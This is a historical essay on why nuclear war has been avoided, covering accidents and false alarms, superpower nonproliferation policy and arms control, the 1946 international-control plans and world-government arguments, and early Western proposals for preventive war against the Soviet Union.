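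One way to judge how lucky the world has been is to count the safeguards still intact when an incident ended. A robust system stops most faults early, with several independent safeguards untouched. At Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, a B-52 broke up in the air and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and on one of them only the last safety device, a switch, held. Katzenstein counts three failures out of four devices, and Arms Control Wonk counts five out of six. By Pelopidas's definition even this was not luck, because a device built to prevent an explosion prevented one. The margin was still very thin, and Katzenstein adds that the same type of switch failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years.

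The safety record of the weapons themselves is still the best evidence for the robustness view. Rowan writes in *A Perfect Record* that no warhead detonated accidentally in the first seventy years of the nuclear age, and that engineers had designed the weapons to prevent it. Rowan also warns that American risk assessments may not properly account for human error, and that the public can see little of them.

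The outcomes of false alarms and crises depend more on people. If officers in different countries, under different rules, all hold their fire, their restraint probably comes from something they share, such as training or dread of the consequences. If their colleagues would have acted differently, safety depended on who was on duty. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in September 1983, said it was lucky he was on shift that night. Weiner agrees, and thinks another officer would probably have reported an attack and so started a nuclear war. But that claim is untested, and Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. The submarine incident of October 1962 is stronger evidence for luck. In Arms Control Wonk's version, two of the three officers with a say voted to fire a nuclear torpedo and only Vasili Arkhipov refused, so men in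 the same place with the same information chose differently.

It also matters whether the people who averted disaster were following their instructions. Chatham House's 2014 report *Too Close for Comfort*, which Pelopidas co-wrote, found that individuals had averted disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. Petrov, for example, disobeyed orders to report any apparent attack. His case looks like a good outcome produced by a failed control. A defender of the system can answer that a person placed between a computer and a general is of little use unless he may doubt the computer. Petrov also relied on more than instinct. Radar operators had told him that they could not confirm a launch, so a cross-check was partly working.

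Katzenstein recounts that Petrov's superiors reprimanded him, officially for a mistake in the logbook, and denied him promotion. Their response helps to settle which description fits, because a command that had counted on officers to use their judgment would have had good reason to praise him and teach others to do the same.

Historians can ask these questions about only a few incidents, most of them American or Soviet. Sagan built his case mainly on the United States because it had released the most evidence and its professional military and firm civilian control made it a hard test for his theory. He inferred that other countries would have the same problems, but worse. In most of those countries, the records that could confirm or refute this are still closed.

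## The view that a few leading states did the managing

Waltz and Sagan disagree about how a typical nuclear state behaves. Other scholars doubt that the record holds much evidence about typical states, because the United States and the Soviet Union built nearly all the warheads and worked hard to keep other countries from building any. On this view, the nuclear age was never fully decentralized. The two superpowers managed their allies and, to some extent, each other, so the outcome is weak evidence about how equally powerful states would have coped.

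### Keeping friends and enemies from the bomb

Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that the United States has tried since 1945 to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the consequences when they spread anyway. He ranks this aim with containing communism and opening world markets. Historians had rarely connected the tools it used, which include treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive military action. The United States used them on both friends and enemies, to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action.

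A promise of protection restrains an ally by removing much of its reason to want its own bomb and by giving it something to lose. In the mid-1970s American officials warned South Korea that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would endanger its whole relationship with the United States, and South Korea dropped the purchase. Bell (2023) also lists West Germany, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded out of their nuclear programs.

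When prevention failed, the United States tried to keep the new weapons hidden. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, discussed in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), describes deals in which Israel, South Africa and Pakistan agreed not to test or declare their weapons. An open test might have pushed neighbors to seek their own weapons and made the American campaign against proliferation look hopeless.

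Waltz's theory has trouble explaining why Washington tried so hard to stop the spread of nuclear weapons if, as the theory holds, their spread makes the world more peaceful. But Gavin's theory may be too broad. Julia Macdonald, one of the forum's reviewers, notes that his list of tools is so long that it is hard to say which American policies fall outside it. The list even includes stationing nuclear weapons on allied territory, which can reassure an ally or make it want weapons of its own.

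### Why two rivals both wanted a closed club

Some scholars see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Others see it as a grand bargain, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two accounts in a game-theoretic model.

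In their model, most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than in one with many, so they will go without the bomb if they expect others to do the same. A few want it regardless. If those few succeed, their neighbors lose their reason to hold back, so somebody has to stop the few, and only the superpowers have the means. Coercion is a heavy burden, however, and neither superpower will take it on alone. If Washington punished a country for its nuclear program, Moscow could gain by offering that country shelter, or by arming clients of its own. Both superpowers therefore have to forgo such gains. They can manage the policing only because most countries comply without it.

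In the 1950s each superpower still saw advantages in helping selected allies with their nuclear programs. Coe and Vaynman think the experience with France and China changed the superpowers' minds. Both countries became much harder to control as they acquired nuclear weapons. France left NATO's military command, and China became Moscow's open rival. From then on each superpower policed its own side and avoided protecting countries that the other was trying to restrain. The Soviet Union, for instance, took back used fuel from the reactors it supplied to Eastern Europe so its allies could not extract plutonium from it. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and no test took place.

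Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, doubts that troublesome allies were the main cause of the collusion. He thinks Moscow worried about Germany all along, and that Washington changed course once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, because that made nuclear sharing with allies far more dangerous. If he is right, it came from a particular balance of power and a particular quarrel in Europe, and other pairs of rivals may have no such reason to cooperate.

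### How the superpowers bargained over the treaty

The negotiations support Nuti's view that Germany was important. In the early 1960s Washington proposed a multilateral force, later planned as a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews of mixed nationality. Alberque (2017) explains in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* that the force would have given West Germany a voice in nuclear decisions without a bomb of its own. Soviet leaders saw the force as a step toward a German bomb. But they could tolerate NATO's existing arrangements, under which the United States kept control of the warheads it stored in allied countries and would release them only in war.

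In August 1965 the United States presented a draft treaty that barred nuclear states from transferring weapons into another state's "national control", which left room for a jointly run fleet. The Soviet draft a month later denied other states any part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons, which could have outlawed NATO's existing arrangements too. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, thought Moscow might drop the broad wording if Washington gave up the fleet.

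The two governments made roughly that trade in New York in September 1966. Over about a week, their negotiators went through the treaty's first two articles word by word. The Soviets dropped their proposed ban on taking part in nuclear arrangements, and the Americans accepted a ban on transfers through a group of states. West Germany got a permanent seat in a new NATO group for nuclear planning. Secretary of State Dean Rusk admitted to his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, that their governments could not force other countries to sign, but he thought a joint text would give them much more influence. In April 1967 the Americans gave the Soviets a written account of what they had told their allies the treaty allowed. The Soviets did not contradict it, which was all the Americans wanted.

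Other countries then won changes to the treaty, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) shows from declassified American documents. The superpowers' joint draft of August 1967 left the article on safeguards blank. Members of Euratom, Western Europe's atomic energy community, wanted to keep their own inspections, and Moscow distrusted a system run by countries that all belonged to NATO. In January 1968 the Soviets accepted an American text that let Euratom's members deal with the IAEA as a group. Mexico proposed the article on disarmament. Italy and West Germany wanted a time limit, and Washington agreed to 25 years.

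West Germany still did not sign when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, an American briefing paper from 1967, attributed its reluctance to the question of reunification, since the Germans did not want to give up access to nuclear arms forever while Moscow kept their country divided. Willy Brandt's government signed in 1969. India refused to sign, so Pakistan refused too, and Brazil's refusal influenced Argentina and Chile. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict this, because a country's willingness to go without the bomb depends on what it expects its neighbors to do.

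### The suppliers' group

In May 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not broken it, and the exporters had to find another way to keep peaceful nuclear exports from being used to make explosives.

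Seven supplier states began meeting in London in 1975, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union took part, as did France, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The members agreed to sell listed materials and equipment only under safeguards and only to buyers who promised not to use them for any nuclear explosive. They also agreed to be cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because these can produce material for bombs as well as fuel for reactors. The group published its guidelines in 1978.

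Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that such a cartel matters because competing sellers each fear losing the contract, so a buyer can play them off against each other and get sensitive technology with fewer conditions. Great powers can stop this if they cooperate. She expects them to be most successful when one state dominates, less so when there are two superpowers, and least when there are several great powers.

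By Gheorghe's count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014. But the seven include the two superpowers. Without them, the rate was one new nuclear state every six years before the suppliers organized and one every eight years in the rest of the Cold War, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop after 1991 is larger, but it rests on a single case. Controls on legal trade also did not close the black market, and Gheorghe notes that smuggling networks helped both Pakistan and North Korea.

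### Agreements between the rivals

The superpowers also had to manage the danger they posed to each other. During the Cuban missile crisis their messages took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev, partly to save time, announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw his missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were only going to investigate.

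The United States also wanted Soviet weapons to be safe from unauthorized use. In the early 1960s it began fitting its own weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without a code. American officials described the idea openly in the hope that the Soviets would copy it, but kept the detailed designs secret. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it is uncertain how much American advice contributed to them.

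The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with American and Soviet ships and aircraft that harassed each other on the high seas. It required commanders to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and avoid mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, and the meetings continued through the tense early 1980s. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, but the collisions took place in Soviet territorial waters, where the agreement did not apply.

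Two larger agreements of 1972 came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side defenses against missiles at only two sites, later reduced to one. These limits were meant to preserve second-strike capability. A country that could shoot down most of the enemy's retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads, so both sides put several on each missile, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing. The START treaty of 1991 required deep cuts. It allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers, and let inspectors visit the other side's bases.

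The arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow are better evidence of how equals manage a hazard than anything the superpowers did to their allies. No authority stood over either government, and each could watch the other by satellite and respond to cheating by building more weapons. But either could leave, as the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and New START has now expired. Adding a third power makes agreement harder, because a force that matches either rival alone may look too small against both together. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of such an arms race among the United States, China and Russia.

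### Where the policing failed

Washington had most influence over countries that relied on it for defense, and India did not. In late 1967 a Canadian diplomat warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that refusing the Non-Proliferation Treaty could cost her country aid and nuclear cooperation. She replied that with China behind her and Pakistan nearby, she had to keep the option of building the bomb. Moscow did not criticize India's 1974 test. Nuti, citing research by Balazs Szalontai, says this was because West Germany had by then joined the treaty effort and a nuclear India could help balance China.

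The United States made similar exceptions and, like the Soviet Union, put competition with the other superpower first. President Nixon accepted an Israeli arsenal as long as Israel kept it hidden. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear program that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

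Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that American policing of nuclear proliferation became much tougher after the Soviet Union collapsed, because countries could no longer escape pressure by threatening to change sides. In 1995 Washington got the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended indefinitely, which the two superpowers together had failed to do in the 1960s. Yet India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested weapons afterward. The United States was never a central protector, since it faced a rival of roughly equal strength during the Cold War and, even at its strongest, could not safely disarm Russia or China.

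The leading states may also get credit for restraint they did not cause. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Etel Solingen, who thinks leaders' concern for their political survival at home may have mattered more than international pressure. Policing deserves little credit where a government never badly wanted the bomb. Historians have to judge country by country whether that was the case.

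If Gavin, Coe and Vaynman are nevertheless broadly right, the small number of nuclear-armed states mostly reflects two superpowers' influence over allies who needed them. That makes it poor evidence about what would happen among many independent states of similar strength. The absence of nuclear war also becomes less reassuring. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that a successor might face as many as 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s. Nine such states form 36 pairs, while 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but deterrence would have had to work in many more places than it did. Policing other countries also did nothing to prevent false alarms and accidents in the superpowers' own forces.

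If this view is right, the nuclear record would also become weaker evidence as power spreads to more states. *Durable Institution Under Fire* suggests that the treaty's success may have been a product of Cold War bipolarity. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington research group, sees new reasons to doubt that the good record will last. Gheorghe expects more proliferation because of a shift to several great powers, which she says began in about 2014. No state has acquired nuclear weapons since then, but her prediction has not yet had a serious test. Even at the early Cold War rate of one new nuclear state every six years, the chance of none in twelve years would be about 14 percent.

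## The view that only a world authority could remove the danger

Advocates of a world authority start from the fact that nobody polices the leading states, even if those states kept the bomb from dozens of other countries. Independent states have always fought wars, and no treaty can restrain a government that believes its survival is at stake. Deterrence makes war less likely in any one year, but the danger never ends because the weapons and the quarrels remain. A mutual promise to disarm would not end it either, because each state must fear that a rival is cheating, which gives it a reason to cheat as well. Advocates conclude that states could safely give up nuclear weapons only if a central authority protected them.

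### Bohr's warning

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the American and British bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling atomic energy. His memorandum of July 1944, which Bohr (1950) quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN*, warned that a permanent threat to everyone's security might outweigh any temporary advantage. He thought the shared danger gave the wartime allies an unusual chance to settle their differences, and that early consultation would build the trust a control system needed. In March 1945 he added that such a system would require worldwide access to scientific information and international supervision of every major industrial and military enterprise.

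Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Atomic Archive, 1944) records that they agreed to keep the project secret and ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr was leaking nothing to the Russians. Stalin learned of the project anyway. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come from Britain to work on the bomb, was passing information to the Soviet Union.

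### Owning the dangerous plants

Once the bomb was public knowledge, governments took up the idea of international control. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a UN commission on the subject. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, turned to five consultants to prepare the American position, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency.

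Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first tried to design a ban that inspectors would enforce, and *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* explains why they gave up. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onward. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. They could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and the job would not attract the experts it needed. Each government would also suspect its rivals of cheating, and might start a secret program for that reason.

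The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* summarizes their plan, under which an international Atomic Development Authority would control uranium and thorium supplies, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could do other research and operate safer reactors under license. Inspection would become much easier, because anyone else who mined or enriched uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose they claimed.

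This Authority would have been only partly a central protector. The consultants accepted that it could not defend a plant against the country around it, and that any UN guard would be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one country seized those on its soil, the others would still have similar plants available. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that the offender would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The plan mainly offered other states that year of warning, and their own strength was still the final defense against a violator.

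The plan also had a technical weakness. The safer reactors were to run on "denatured" fuel, uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants conceded that a capable country could reverse the process. Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea highly speculative and find that later experience has not supported it. Without denatured fuel, the Authority would have had to run far more of the world's reactors itself.

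### Baruch's punishments and Gromyko's ban

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch was unwilling to just deliver the plan and rewrote parts of it, leaving more of the mining and refining to private companies and making punishment central. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, printed as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift and certain penalties for offenses ranging from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority's work. Under his proposal, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working and the penalties were in place. The Carnegie Endowment notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had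 recommended.

Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by threatening war, and they needed no UN vote to do that. This is a difficulty for any such scheme, because an authority can punish the strongest states only if it is stronger than they are. Baruch did not propose to give the authority its own forces.

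Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The draft had almost no machinery for checking compliance. The *Otago Daily Times*, a New Zealand newspaper, summed up the objection in *Soviet's Proposal* (1946), describing the plan as a prohibition without inspection or sanctions unless the Security Council approved them.

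### Who would go first

The dispute was essentially about sequence, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Americans would give up their bombs only as each stage of international control came into effect, while the Soviets wanted a ban first.

The United States was sending its soldiers home while a large Soviet army remained in Europe, and many American officials saw the bomb as the only counterweight. If the United States destroyed its bombs in exchange for a promise, it would have no reliable way to learn whether a closed country was building its own. Baruch told a New York audience in October 1946 that his country would not give up the bomb unless it knew that others could not make it, according to Papers Past's *United States' Stand*.

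The Soviet Union had the opposite problem. Baruch's plan began with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, which would have shown the Americans what raw materials the Soviet program had. Later inspections could reveal the sites that American bombers would need to hit. Washington could then abandon the process and keep its arsenal, which might have grown because the plan let it go on making bombs in the meantime. Wallace told Truman that Moscow held only two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

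Both fears were reasonable even if the other side meant well at the time, because its intentions could change. The concessions also differed in how easily they could be reversed, since a country can rebuild bombs it has destroyed but cannot make a rival forget where its plants are. Still, a disarmed United States would have faced the Soviet army for as long as the rebuilding took. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection that would have been thorough enough to reassure Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence.

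Neither government was trying very hard to solve this problem. By mid-1946 American officials had lost any hope of agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. However, the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from his files showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, under a Security Council in which he held a veto. Skobeltsyn had warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, so the change may have been tactical. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

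At the end of December 1946, the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet nuclear test (Wu, *The Baruch Plan*, 1972).

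### Einstein and the atomic scientists

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and nearly 70 colleagues warned Truman, in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, that cities everywhere would face sudden annihilation if rival powers held the weapon without control. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein chaired from 1946, argued that bombs would become cheaper and more destructive, that other countries would work out how to make them, and that there would be no defense. It also expected the combatants in any major war to use them. The committee therefore wanted international control of atomic energy and, ultimately, the abolition of war.

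Einstein thought controlling atomic energy would not be enough. The American, British and Canadian governments had conceded in November 1945 that no safeguards could guarantee against a country bent on aggression, since it could throw out the inspectors and start building. In the *Atlantic Monthly* that month, Einstein argued that war was inevitable as long as powerful sovereign states existed, though he would not say when it would come. The bomb had made this old problem more urgent. He wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found a world government with authority over all military matters, and suggested that Moscow draft its constitution first to ease Soviet suspicion. In 1947 four leading Soviet scientists replied publicly that such a government would be a cover for world domination by American capitalism. Skobeltsyn had the same fear about Baruch's Authority, and the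 larger authority Einstein proposed made that fear worse.

### Deudney and Bostrom

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney calls this early response nuclear one-worldism. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he tried to give it a stronger basis by arguing that the danger of living without a common government depends on how quickly and completely the parties can destroy each other. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that individuals needed a ruler because even the weakest could kill the strongest, whereas states were harder to destroy and could manage without one. Over the centuries, better weapons and transport made small states unsafe, and larger ones replaced them. Nuclear missiles can destroy even the largest states within an hour, so by Hobbes's own reasoning, states are now about as vulnerable as individuals without a ruler.

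Deudney opposes a world state that holds all the weapons, because he thinks it would itself be a grave danger. He wants states to restrain each other through very deep arms control, with small arsenals and forces that nobody could launch quickly. He also objects to what he calls nuclear despotism within existing states, where a single leader can order a nuclear attack before a legislature can intervene. His remedy is closer to the 1946 plan than to the world government Einstein proposed, since it too would protect people mainly by making nuclear war slow to start.

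The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader idea, the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a set of worldwide norms with effective enforcement. Bostrom thinks a singleton could end arms races and other contests in which everyone loses. He expects that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, but he does not assume it would be good. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would not have qualified, because any large country could have taken over the Authority's plants on its own soil.

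### Tyranny, civil war and the war that has not come

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), the English novelist George Orwell argued that cheap weapons help ordinary people resist their rulers, while expensive ones strengthen the state. Because the atomic bomb was so hard to make, he expected two or three huge states to divide the world, each too strong to be conquered by the others or overthrown by its own subjects. His reasoning applies with more force to a world government, though he was not writing about one, because it would have no foreign rivals.

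The Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal and still collapsed in 1991, which counts against Orwell. But its people could compare their lives with those in the West, and it had spent heavily on competing with outside enemies. A world tyranny would have neither weakness. Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. He also guessed in 1945 that an atomic war might kill two thirds of humanity but leave enough people and books to restore civilization. If survivors can recover from a war but nobody can overthrow the tyranny, his preference is much harder to defend. To prevent such a tyranny, Deudney proposes dividing the authority's powers so that no one can seize them all.

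Kenneth Waltz raised a different objection in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where he called the prospect of world government "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". Groups that distrust each other would fight to control an institution that could rule them all. He noted that the deadliest wars of the century after Napoleon took place inside states. The Taiping Rebellion in China, for example, may have killed 20 million people. The plan proposed by the consultants of 1946 partly meets this objection, because capturing the headquarters of their Authority would not have given anyone control of its plants around the world. But scattering the plants also left the Authority unable to hold them against their host countries. An authority strong enough to stop every state would be worth fighting over, and weakening it to avoid that fight would reduce the protection it offers.

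The most obvious objection is that the predicted war has not happened. The British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years, and he was wrong. Bertrand Russell was so sure war was coming that he wanted the United States to threaten it first, to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. Einstein gave no date, so eighty-one years without the predicted war do not refute him. Even a small annual risk would make war almost certain in the long run.

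But that near certainty assumes that the hazard never falls. If it began at 1 in 200 a year and halved every fifty years, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 30 percent. War is therefore not inevitable among sovereign states if they can keep reducing the danger, though 30 percent is still a terrible risk. To be the safer choice, a central protector would need a lower total risk than that, including the chance of tyranny or civil war.

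### What Zaidi and Dafoe draw from the episode

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the control plans for lessons about other powerful technologies, particularly artificial intelligence. They were struck by how far the plans got. Within a year of Hiroshima, the only country with the bomb had officially proposed to give it up on certain conditions. They think governments can take up ideas that would normally seem naive when a technology is frightening and the political order is already in upheaval.

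The support was shallow, however. Baruch and his advisers wanted a deal only if it cost the United States little. Secrecy also left officials poorly informed. In January 1946 American war planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Many people believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal, although scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was public and the hard part was industrial. Even so, the authors doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success would have required a very different world, perhaps one where the two powers were equally strong or their leaders worried far more about an arms race.

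Several of the differences they list would make artificial intelligence harder to control than the bomb. Private companies lead its development, the knowledge is widely shared, and outsiders would find violations harder to detect than a nuclear test. A state with a second-strike capability gains little from more warheads, but the authors saw no similar point at which a state would have enough artificial intelligence. They also judged in 2021 that agreement would be easier because the great powers knew more about each other than Truman and Stalin had, and their interests were less directly opposed. They caution that all this comes from one episode, in which a single shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American.

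## Proposals to attack the Soviet Union before it was fully armed, 1945 to 1954

While diplomats argued over international control, some officers, officials and public figures in the United States and Britain wanted to exploit the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. A few wanted to bomb the Soviet Union outright. Others wanted to threaten to bomb it unless it accepted Western terms, and hoped the threat would be enough.

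### Groves, Churchill and von Neumann

In January 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote a memorandum that opens the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a published collection of official papers from that year. Groves wrote that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would let no foreign power have atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally they trusted completely. If any other country began to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. Groves described what such a policy would require but did not recommend an attack. He also saw no great hurry. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* quotes him telling the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in complete secrecy.

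Winston Churchill was out of office from 1945 to 1951, and he spoke more bluntly in private than in public. His doctor, Lord Moran, noted in his diary in August 1946 that Churchill thought the West should not wait until Russia was ready. In April 1948 the American ambassador in London reported that Churchill wanted to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed. In public that October, he said only that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement if it made its demands while it alone had the bomb. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, lists Churchill among those whose logic implied that the West should fight a preventive war against Stalin, as it should have done against Hitler. But Churchill had no authority over American bombs, and after he returned to power he pressed for talks with Stalin's successors.

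John von Neumann, a mathematician who cofounded game theory and advised the American military on weapons, supposedly said that if anyone proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher David Blitz traces the remark through two later books to a *Life* magazine article published just after von Neumann's death in 1957. The remark set no condition that the Soviets could meet to avoid being bombed. However, a secondhand quip is weak evidence of what he advised the government to do, or when.

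### What Bertrand Russell urged

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued publicly for years that war against the Soviet Union could be justified. He had opposed the First World War but supported the Second, and he believed only a world government could prevent a third. In October 1945 he proposed that the United States lead a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If Moscow refused after being given time to consider, he argued, war would be justified and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that a Western alliance should offer Russia membership and go to war if it declined. He was inclined to think Russia would give way.

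Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes a call to attack immediately from a call to attack unless the Soviets accept international controls. He also asks whether the person making the conditional threat expects the Soviets to accept. Perkins finds that Russell never publicly urged an unconditional attack, and that until 1947 he thought the threat of war would probably make the Soviets accept controls. Russell lost confidence in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, that war would be worthwhile even if it left Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries". He did not think the Russians would yield without war.

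In November 1948 Bertrand Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. If Soviet policy did not change, he said, the West could fight before Russia had atomic bombs, fight afterward at a frightful cost, or submit. He called submission unthinkable and the choice between the other two clear. Newspapers reported that he wanted immediate war, which he denied. In the main part of the talk he had urged the West to strengthen its alliance in the hope that Moscow would see it could not win a war.

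Blitz thinks even "conditional preventive war" is the wrong name for Russell's policy, because Russell threatened war in order to avoid it. He compares Russell to a police officer who wants a confession, not an execution, and so tells a suspect that he will face the death penalty unless he confesses. The philosopher Douglas Lackey, whom Perkins quotes, answers that a demand to give up national sovereignty is so extreme that the condition hardly matters.

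The risk in Russell's policy depended on how likely the Soviets were to refuse. If they were 90 percent likely to give way, he was proposing a 10 percent chance of atomic war, but if they were only 10 percent likely to, his policy was close to a plan for war. He accepted that the threat had to be real, telling the BBC in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". The Marseille letter shows that he privately favored the policy while expecting it to lead to war.

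In 1953 Russell called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". When a BBC interviewer asked him about it in 1959, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", then explained that he had meant pressure backed by a readiness to fight. The two statements are compatible if he was denying that he had called for an immediate attack and admitting that he had favored threatening one. But he also claimed to have forgotten ever favoring threats, and his autobiography mentions only a private letter and a speech, both from 1948. Perkins finds it hard to believe that he forgot, because in his 1953 denial Russell referred readers to a 1951 letter in which he had admitted hoping that threats would work. Perkins suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the peace movement, wanted to draw attention away from the Marseille letter. Blitz blames exasperation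 and confusion after years of the same accusation.

### Officers who wanted to strike first

Among American officers, the idea grew out of theories of air power, which held that no defense could stop every bomber, so the surest protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers on the ground. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows how some officers turned this into a new definition of aggression. An official study of the bombing of Japan, written mainly by General Orvil Anderson, argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended for another country's eventual destruction. By that definition, attacking the force would be self-defense.

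In its final report, released in December 1947, the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini said Americans should revise their traditional view of aggression and have forces ready to attack before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed these passages when they sent the report to President Truman, and told him that the decision was political and therefore his. They did not argue against the change, but Truman never made it.

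The most public calls for war came in the summer of 1950, a year after the first Soviet nuclear test and two months into the Korean War. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston on 25 August that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation ...". The State Department disowned the speech. Matthews kept his post until the following year, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

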